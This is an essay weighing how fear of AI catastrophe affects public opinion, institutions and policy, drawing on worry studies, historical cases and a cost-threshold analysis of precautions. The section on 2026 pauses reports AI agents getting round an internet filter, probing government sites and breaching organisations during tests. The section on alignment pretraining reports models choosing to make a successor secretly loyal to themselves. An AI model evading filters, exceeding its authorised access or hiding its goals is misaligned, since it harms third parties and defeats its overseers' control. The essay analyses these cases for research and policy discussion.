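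Most of this research concerns health, and the closest comparison to AI risk is a small group of messages about the environment and society. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for these, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, whose review covers some of the same studies, found 0.24 for a similar group, with a margin of error ranging from almost nothing to 0.45. Fear appeals may well work less reliably on problems that people cannot solve alone, though neither review can show that this explains their results.

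Hubinger's warning, which came with an admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, is an almost pure example of threat without efficacy. Witte's model predicts that readers who believed him and saw nothing they could do would try to relieve their fear. They might avoid the news, joke about the warning, or decide it was a publicity exercise.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. The prediction fits some of the people Meier and colleagues interviewed, who knew about threats from AI but thought resistance was pointless. But discouraging messages did not generally backfire in experiments, and people in Billet's survey who expected the world to end in their lifetime wanted to take action that required sacrifices.

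Campaigners should also be careful about using the model to explain away their critics. A reader who dismisses a warning about AI may be suppressing her fear, but she may also have considered the threat, judged it small, and so never reached the second judgement. The two look much the same from outside, and calling her scepticism denial addresses her supposed motive rather than her reasons.

The remedies proposed in warnings about AI differ in how easily the audience can carry them out and how well they might work. Clark asked people to demand information from AI companies, which anyone can do, though it may achieve little. Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide halt, which he thinks would work, but only governments could enforce it. If the findings of Bigsby and Albarracín apply here, Yudkowsky would persuade more people by explaining how a halt could succeed than by assuring them that it is easy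 to write to a senator. The findings may well not apply, though, because most of the messages in their review were about changing personal habits, not influencing a government.

People inside AI companies are in a different position, because they can act directly. The Anthropic staff Coxon described face a frightening threat, and building superintelligence first seems to them both effective and within their power. In Witte's model, this would count as danger control, although Coxon thinks it makes the danger worse. The model has people choosing between responses by how effective they seem, which people can misjudge.

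Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people to support their case.

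This advice fits Witte's model, because people can more easily imagine losing their own job than human extinction. But the most common worry may not be the most important one. A campaigner who cares mainly about extinction could win a large audience by talking about jobs, but that audience may want remedies such as retraining or unemployment pay, which would do nothing to stop an AI system escaping control.

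### Whether headlines about catastrophe hide present harms

Ball and many other critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. This fear, like Agar and Vilaça's concern about charismatic threats, relies on the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry. If they do, frightening them about a future catastrophe should make them less concerned about present harms.

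Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the items would differ in content but not tone. Each participant read five items on one theme, either AI catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

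Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The catastrophe headlines increased ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had these effects on ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation:

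| Rating of present harms | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment remained clearly significant. That rise is some evidence against distraction, and suggests that bad news about AI may make people slightly more suspicious of it in general.

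The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. By a rough calculation from its published figures, the headlines are unlikely to have reduced either the likelihood or the impact rating by more than about 0.2 points out of 10. Participants in every group still rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and rated present harms as more likely.

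*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats this as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Her wording fits the evidence better. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from months of coverage. They also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could give every one the highest score. And they mostly rated what AI could do and how much it would matter. Those ratings are closer to beliefs about risk than to worry. Someone might still believe that biased algorithms are harmful while thinking about them less often.

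### Climate worry during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Researchers had earlier found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, apparently because people were worrying about money. If worry is finite, a deadly disease that closed schools and workplaces should have reduced that concern more.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. On three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, they found no significant change. On the fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

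In June 2020, 55 per cent thought climate change was a bigger threat than COVID-19 to the future of the world, and 33 per cent thought the reverse. Opinion was almost evenly divided on which was the bigger threat to the United Kingdom. Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of the researchers, had reported the earlier effect of the recession, so she had no obvious reason to want the hypothesis to fail.

The researchers also examined about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020, while 1.5 per cent contained "covid". Attention to climate change therefore fell by more than half, but people's opinion of how serious it was hardly changed. This comparison is only suggestive because the people who tweet and the people who answer surveys are different groups.

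A third of the survey's 2019 participants did not return in 2020, and it also had no comparison group that lived through those months without a pandemic. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and Australian wildfires might have increased concern about the climate while COVID-19 reduced it. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the whole result, since the pandemic affected people's lives far more directly. They suggested that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. They also acknowledged measuring beliefs more than feelings.

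Other studies have found a decline. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, reports some evidence that worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and that it falls during armed conflicts. It describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. A possible explanation for the conflicting findings is that a new danger takes over people's thoughts and conversations much more easily than it changes their opinions about an old one.

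If that also holds for AI, a dramatic warning such as Coxon's could push stories about biased algorithms out of the news for a few weeks without persuading anyone that bias matters less. Long-held concerns may also be harder to displace than recent ones, and most people's worry about AI is still quite new.

### How legislators and funders divide their time and money

Critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of governments and charities, which the experiments did not study. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on facial recognition, and a finance minister has to divide a budget between competing causes. Members of the public can be concerned about both issues without having to choose between them. In a 2020 study, *Credible Threat*, people who saw a greater threat from pandemic coronavirus or from climate change were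 more likely to want government spending on research to reduce it, and a respondent can support both kinds of spending.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's work as evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether such talk affects funding, expertise and institutional agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' view that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

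Critics who say that warnings of extinction have distracted people from AI's present harms would need to show more than that extinction has become a prominent topic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that the warnings caused this distraction by attracting investment and hype to AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily prevent anyone from dealing with present harms. But it accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about systems that do not exist yet and explicitly play down the harm that current ones do.

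Researchers could test this by following the same legislative committees and grant-making foundations for several years and checking whether the number of hearings and grants on discrimination, fraud and jobs fell when work on extinction increased. They would also need to find out where the new money came from. A donor who funds research on controlling superintelligence might otherwise have bought mosquito nets, in which case the grant did not reduce funding for research on biased algorithms.

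## What people and institutions have done when afraid

Historical cases show what frightened people do when lives are at stake, which experiments with film clips and leaflets cannot. But each case happened only once, so anyone claiming that fear did harm or good has to estimate what would have happened without it. Researchers have made detailed estimates of this kind for terrorism and nuclear power. For the end of the Cold War and for AI, the evidence is mostly what people wrote at the time and the order of events.

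### Driving instead of flying

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the term *dread risk* for an unlikely event that kills many people at once. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, he suspected that many Americans were driving to avoid flying, and that some were dying on the road. Driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

Gigerenzer (2006) reported in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* that airline passengers travelled 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 per cent fewer in December. Americans also drove more. They drove 0.9 per cent further in the first eight months of 2001 than a year earlier, and 2.8 per cent further in the last three. The increase was largest on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys, and it faded after about a year.

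Gigerenzer then compared the number of fatal crashes with the monthly average for 1996 to 2000, allowing for a small increase that had begun before the attacks. Over the next 12 months there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, and he estimated that 1,595 people died in them, about six times the 256 people who died on the four planes. The excess averaged about 125 crashes a month, or roughly 4 per cent. Monthly counts had sometimes differed from the average by almost that much in earlier years, so an excess in any single month would be weak evidence, but he found one in all 12.

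Gigerenzer had estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, after the September 11 attacks. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) reanalysed that period in *Driving under the influence (of stress)* and found no significant national increase in either driving or road deaths. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, give one reason for the disagreement. Between 1970 and 2004, Americans typically drove 2.91 per cent further in any month than in the same month a year before. By that standard, the increase after the attacks was ordinary, and driving had grown unusually slowly in the months before them.

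Su and colleagues did find more road deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents involving alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress made people who lived near the attacks drive worse. If so, the attacks still caused road deaths, but telling people how safe it is to fly would not have prevented them.

Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with state-by-state figures showing that driving had increased most where people had the most highway and the most cars, and that deaths had risen where driving had. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) adjusted for trends, weather and road conditions and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, or nearly 1,000 in three months. That is almost three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period, in which Su and colleagues found no clear increase.

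None of these researchers knew why any particular driver was on the road. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* suggests that Gigerenzer committed the *ecological fallacy*, drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for a whole population. New security checks had also made flying slower, and some people may have driven to avoid the queues. Some Americans probably died because they were afraid to fly, but the figure of 1,595 is an estimate based on one choice of baseline, as Gigerenzer emphasised, though people often quote it as an exact count.

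After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. They did not drive more, and road deaths fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found that people made 7.1 per cent fewer journeys on the Underground than expected from past trends and 10.6 per cent more by bicycle. Cycling in London caused about 16 times as many deaths per trip as the Underground. In the second half of the year, 1,604 cyclists were hurt or killed, 214 more than expected, while car casualties did not rise.

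The London estimate is also uncertain. Cycling casualties were already slightly above the prediction before the bombings, and allowing for that would reduce the excess to about 175. Buses were safer than bicycles or the Underground, but one of the bombs exploded on a bus.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany was getting about a quarter of its electricity from 17 nuclear reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. About 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power in the following weeks. Angela Merkel's government, which had recently agreed to keep the reactors running longer, took eight of them offline almost immediately. By May it had decided to close them all by 2022.

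Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to estimate what each German power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They concluded that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reports their estimate of 1,100 such deaths a year.

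Two years later, the version published in an economics journal gave a lower and wider range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The deaths still made up most of the cost, so the total depends heavily on the price economists put on a life, which comes to at least $7.6 million in the working paper.

Estimates of the deaths differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, puts the total at 5,800. The 2020 estimate implies more than 7,000 by the end of 2017 alone. The campaign group WePlanet estimates about 24,000 up to March 2026. All of them attribute deaths to the closures, because burning coal pollutes the air and running a reactor hardly does.

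It is harder to say how many of those deaths resulted from fear after Fukushima. Around 2000, a previous government had negotiated a very similar plan, also ending in 2022, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. Jarvis and colleagues compared the closures with no phase-out at all. To isolate the effect of the 2011 alarm, they would have to compare the closures with Merkel's earlier schedule, under which the last reactor would have closed in the 2030s and some older ones sooner. That comparison would give a smaller figure.

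The closures also had benefits, since a closed reactor cannot melt down and produces no more waste. Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of these benefits were far below $12 billion a year. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) grants that the benefits are hard to measure. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power. He said the study had avoided the more important question of how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops burning fossil fuels.

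In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out of nuclear power. Many remembered the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal-fired power station. Agar and Vilaça would say that a meltdown has a charisma that coal smoke lacks.

Jarvis and colleagues also cite research on Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima, which found that the shutdown raised electricity prices, so people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

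### Reagan and *The Day After*

According to the Reagan Foundation's notes on the president's diary, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, on 20 November 1983. President Ronald Reagan had seen it at Camp David six weeks earlier and wrote in his diary for 10 October that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Four years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, under which their countries destroyed nearly 2,700 intermediate-range missiles. In 1991 the two countries agreed in the START I treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons as well.

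Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the film and the other events of that autumn with "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan's diary only partly supports this. His immediate reaction was that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. In his entry for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to argue that it "shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Within days of the broadcast, the first new American missiles had arrived in West Germany and the Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks.

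The aim of the INF Treaty also predated the film, since Reagan had proposed eliminating all such missiles in November 1981. Melvyn Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, argues that Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and avoid Armageddon mattered more than his military build-up. If Leffler is right, fear did contribute to the treaties, but Reagan had held that fear for years, and the film could at most have strengthened it.

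Perhaps more importantly, Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He and his secretary of state discussed setting up channels to Moscow. Earlier that month, NATO had rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, and Washington later received reports that some Soviet officials had feared it was cover for a real attack.

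Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, gave two accounts of how the president reacted to Soviet fears that he would strike first. According to War on the Rocks, McFarlane said in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking their fear to put pressure on him. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, he later recalled that "it did bother him" that they could believe this. Both accounts may be true of different times, but historians have to rely on memories like these to work out what Reagan felt.

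Fear of nuclear war also led Reagan towards a very different policy. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the same fear led him to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons with Gorbachev, but it also made him unwilling to confine the plan to the laboratory, and the talks broke down over this.

The treaties have several other explanations. George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that the arms build-up had worked, but Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, points out that Gorbachev and his advisers denied being overawed by it. Wittner gives much of the credit to the movement against nuclear weapons, whose members were themselves frightened. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, thinks the treaty depended on the two leaders coming to trust each other. Gorbachev came to power only in 1985, and it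 is hard to imagine any of the three elderly men who preceded him signing the treaty, however frightened Reagan was.

### Why OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google

People gave fear of another developer's AI as one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. The founders' emails became public after co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014.

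OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. Two months later, Elon Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). They shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, and they also feared that Musk could do so himself if he got the control over OpenAI that he was asking for.

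Fear of falling behind then became a reason to raise money. In December 2018 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, wrote to its leaders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following year and raised a billion dollars from Microsoft.

These emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another, but people recruiting a rich donor have reasons to stress what worries him. Ambition and scientific curiosity would also have drawn them to the work. Their greatest fear in these messages was about who would control the technology, though Altman also wanted safety to be a first-class requirement.

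Whether their fear sped up the race depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google already had a capable chatbot that it had not released to the public. ChatGPT's success pushed Google into releasing a rival within months, and investors put large sums into the industry. By then, several OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company's direction had left to found Anthropic, which became another competitor. OpenAI probably brought the public race forward by at least a year or two, though someone else might have started it soon afterwards, since the methods were published and the necessary chips were getting cheaper.

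Altman's fear of Google would not have led him to build AI if he had thought people could stop its development. He gave no argument in his email for believing that they couldn't.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused or delayed work on their models several times in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI suspended other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

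The timing suggests that incidents prompted these decisions more than public alarm did. The August pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's admission on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both came before Coxon's resignation made headlines. The September pause came after it, but both explanations for that pause involve agents seen doing something they were not supposed to do. In its report, OpenAI traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got round an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

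Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down, yet he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently postpone a release without sharing Coxon's fears. It may also worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, and these are good reasons to fix a product that breaks into other people's computers.

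Fear may still have influenced how seriously people took each incident. A model that sends questions to a chatbot without permission has done little harm, and a company that saw AI as ordinary software might have fixed the filter and carried on. OpenAI stopped far more than the affected training run. That makes sense if its staff already believed that a more capable system could use the same kind of gap to escape, and many of them had worried about this for years. They had reason to take even a small failure seriously, and now they had a specific problem to fix.

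In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months out of fear, although no incident had occurred. The alarm proved false. The delay did little damage, but it also revealed no fault for the company to fix.

The pauses of 2026 were short, and nobody has yet shown that they made the systems much safer. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within a week of restarting its largest run, and the incident with the chatbot happened less than three weeks later.

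### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Fear can also be dangerous when a frightened person acts alone. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Prosecutors alleged that he had been carrying a document about the danger AI poses to humanity, but an allegation does not prove what he did or why.

Even if the prosecutors were right about the motive, one attack is very weak evidence of how frightened people usually behave, and no evidence of how dangerous AI is. Tens of millions of people worry about AI, and almost all of them do nothing more drastic than complain. But a message that reaches 100 million people can do harm even if only one of them responds violently. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may come to see violence as self-defence, particularly if he thinks nothing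 else can work.

The belief would be a mistake even on its own terms, because OpenAI and its competitors would carry on without Altman. An attack is also likely to win the company sympathy and discredit people who want it to slow down. Campaigners can't control everyone who hears them, but they can say plainly that violence is wrong and would not work. They can also suggest lawful things to do, which makes frightening messages more persuasive.

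### Whether stories of hostile AI make AI hostile

Language models learn from text, and much of the text about AI describes it deceiving people, seizing power or killing everyone. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such stories will learn that this is how an AI behaves, and then behave that way. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. If this happens, people who write about their fear of AI are making that behavior more likely.

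Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used ordinary web text for one version and removed most of the text about AI for another. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to ordinary text, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

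They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Most of the questions matched situations in the invented documents, but Tice and colleagues kept 1,503 separate to see whether any effect would spread. The models chose the bad action this often:

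| Training text | Matching questions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad AI had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others. A model picking at random would choose the bad action half the time, so even 51 per cent does not show a strong preference for it. The stories of good AI had a much larger effect, which spread to situations the model had not read about.

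The second row is better evidence for the worry, because removing text about AI reduced bad choices on both sets of questions. But the filter removed over 9 per cent of the main training text, including much ordinary discussion of AI, technical papers about models that cheat, company announcements, and science fiction about machines such as HAL 9000. The result therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from predictions of doom.

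Companies also train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has already been trained on clear examples of it. Adding the stories in other ways did cause a lasting increase in bad choices, so the order and timing of training seem to matter. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about good AI.

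These results are multiple-choice answers from a model far smaller than those companies now sell. A model that picks the right answer on a test may still act differently when it has a computer and a long task. The study does give developers a precaution that sacrifices little ability, since adding the good stories lowered average scores on standard ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. Asking frightened people to stop publishing would achieve less and would deprive everyone else of their arguments.

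### What the frightened did instead

Americans, Spaniards and Londoners all avoided the kind of transport that terrorists had attacked. Whether more of them got hurt depended largely on what they used instead. Spaniards may have been less afraid, after decades of attacks by Basque separatists, but they also had fewer cars and better public transport. The German government faced a similar choice on a larger scale. It was building wind and solar power quickly, and if it had used them to close coal plants first and reactors later, it could have responded to the same fear with far fewer deaths.

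Reagan and Gorbachev had a safer alternative because each could give up missiles if the other did, and the treaty let inspectors check. OpenAI's founders thought they had no such option. Altman dismissed the possibility of stopping AI in one sentence, though nobody had yet seriously tried to negotiate limits. He may have been right, but people who are sure that a danger can't be prevented will look only for ways to come out ahead, and their rivals will have reason to do the same.

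It also matters whether people can change course when they learn more. OpenAI could restart its training after two weeks. Germany could not easily reopen a reactor once engineers had started dismantling it, and nobody can undo the competition that followed ChatGPT.

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened. Histories rarely mention an engineer who felt uneasy, checked a valve and prevented an accident, so fear may do more good than the record suggests. They also tend to omit small harms, such as someone being too nervous to take a useful medicine.

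An AI company that stops is like a person who stays at home instead of driving, but only if nobody more careless catches up in the meantime. If a rival would use the time to build the same system with fewer precautions, pausing could be as dangerous as continuing. To judge whether that was the case, the company would need some way to find out what the rival was doing.

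## How much evidence a warning of catastrophe needs

Two people can agree that an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still disagree about whether to act, because the decision also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and on the precaution's cost, effectiveness and possible side effects. People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Similarly, someone can support precautions against AI without thinking catastrophe is probable, or oppose them without thinking it is impossible.

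### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss of *L*. If people do nothing, they lose *pL* on average. A precaution that costs *C* and is certain to prevent the disaster is therefore worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 1,000, the threshold is a probability of 0.1 per cent.

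Few precautions remove a risk entirely. If this one removes a tenth of it, it saves 0.1 × *p* × 1,000 on average, which exceeds its cost of 1 only when *p* is above 1 per cent.

A precaution can also cause a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent, with probability *q*. When *p* is 5 per cent, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk saves 5 on average. If *q* is just 0.4 per cent, the precaution also adds an average loss of 4, which together with its certain cost of 1 cancels the saving.

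| Precaution costing 1 against a loss of 1,000 | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Removes the whole risk | 0.1% |
| Removes a tenth of the risk | 1% |
| Removes a tenth, with a 0.4% chance of causing an equal loss | 5% |

With these costs, the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament should both accept the first precaution and reject the third, even though the experts typically put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Their disagreement would matter only for the second precaution.

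The costs are invented, and the real ones may be as hard to estimate as the probability. But they clearly differ between policies. Making a company test a model before releasing it is fairly cheap and very unlikely to start a war. A worldwide halt enforced by air strikes would be expensive and might start one. A policy's expense and dangers may matter more than whether the risk from AI is 3 or 0.38 per cent.

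The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company bears the cost of delaying a model but would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. If it counts 10 of the 1,000 as its own loss, it will not accept a loss of 1 to remove the danger until the risk passes 10 per cent. This is a reason for governments to set the threshold, even if everyone at the company is honest and calm.

Fear can mislead people about any of these quantities. The most a precaution is worth doubles when the probability doubles, so someone prone to probability neglect will do too much to avoid a small risk or too little to avoid a large one. Someone thinking only about the first disaster may also forget to consider *q*.

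### Why a good alarm is often wrong

Randolph Nesse, who studies the evolutionary origins of disease, used the same rule to explain why healthy bodies so often overreact. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), he considers an animal that hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent.

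Of 100 noises right at that threshold, 99 will be false alarms. Running from all of them uses 10,000 calories, as many as the animal would lose in the one real attack. The share of false alarms among all the animal's responses will be lower than the 99 per cent Nesse gives, because it will also run from louder noises, which are more often lions. But he is right that frequent false alarms can be normal. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn the toast because a less sensitive one would sometimes miss a fire.

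Most warnings that lead only to a small precaution, such as another month of tests, should turn out to be false alarms. Someone who has never raised a false alarm has probably been waiting for too much evidence. Critics therefore can't show that such warnings were unjustified just by listing failed predictions of doom. OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing GPT-2 may have been a reasonable precaution, even though the feared harm did not follow.

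The principle doesn't excuse every false alarm, because an alarm that rings at random will also be wrong most of the time. A good alarm is more likely to ring when there is a fire than when there isn't. Natural selection adjusted animals' fear over countless encounters with predators, but no similar process has adjusted people's fear of superintelligence.

*An Online Anomaly Detection Approach for Fault Detection on Fire Alarm Systems* also notes that frequent false alarms usually make people less sensitive to real ones. For a warning about AI, *C* therefore includes the harm done when people ignore later warnings because of it, which makes *C* larger than it first appears.

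Better information can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. A smoke alarm that could distinguish smoke from steam would go off less often and still detect as many fires. A reliable way to find out what an AI system is trying to do would have the same advantage, and would help people who think the danger is exaggerated as much as people who don't.

Nesse also points out that doctors can often safely give drugs to suppress anxiety, a cough or a fever, because the body usually reacts more strongly than it needs to. But occasionally the reaction is necessary, and a patient whose cough is suppressed too much after surgery can get pneumonia. Similarly, reassuring people about AI could usually be harmless but do great harm the one time their fear is warranted.

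### Precautions with dangers of their own

The threshold rule supports Jonas's view that the bad forecast should take priority when the precaution requires few resources and is safe, because even a small probability of a very large loss is then worth acting on.

Jonas's position has less support when the precaution is itself dangerous. Suppose a precaution removes a fraction *r* of the extinction risk *p* but adds an extinction risk *q* of its own. It is worth taking when *rp* is greater than *C*/*L* + *q*, where *C* is the precaution's cost and *L* is the loss from extinction. Jonas treated that loss as infinite. As *L* grows, *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero, so ordinary costs such as lost profits stop mattering, but *q* does not shrink. People still have to work out whether the precaution prevents more extinction risk than it creates, and they can't do that by raising the stakes or imagining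 them more vividly.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) makes a broader objection to the *precautionary principle*, which has influenced environmental law around the world. In the principle's strongest form, anyone whose activity might be harmful must prove that it is safe, and governments should regulate it even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that this version is useless because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Applied to AI, it would forbid a company to release a powerful model, because the model might cause a disaster, and would also forbid the government to stop the release, because the model might have helped to cure a disease.

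People often miss this problem because they see only some of the risks. Sunstein calls one such mistake *system neglect*, which means overlooking the wider effects of a regulation. Nuclear power is one of his examples, and Germany's closing of reactors while coal-fired power stations kept running fits the description well.

His objection does not affect weaker versions of the principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is close to the threshold rule, which takes cost into account and does not require certainty.

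Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that people should take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay now for benefits in the distant future.
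- People can sometimes estimate the probability of a harm (*risk*) and sometimes cannot (*uncertainty*), and it may make sense to pay more attention to the worst case when they can't.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this principle to AI and concludes that the principle would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. That conclusion is reasonable for regulation in general, but it doesn't show which regulations are worth their cost. Sunstein thought governments should choose the methods that reduce a catastrophic risk at the lowest cost.

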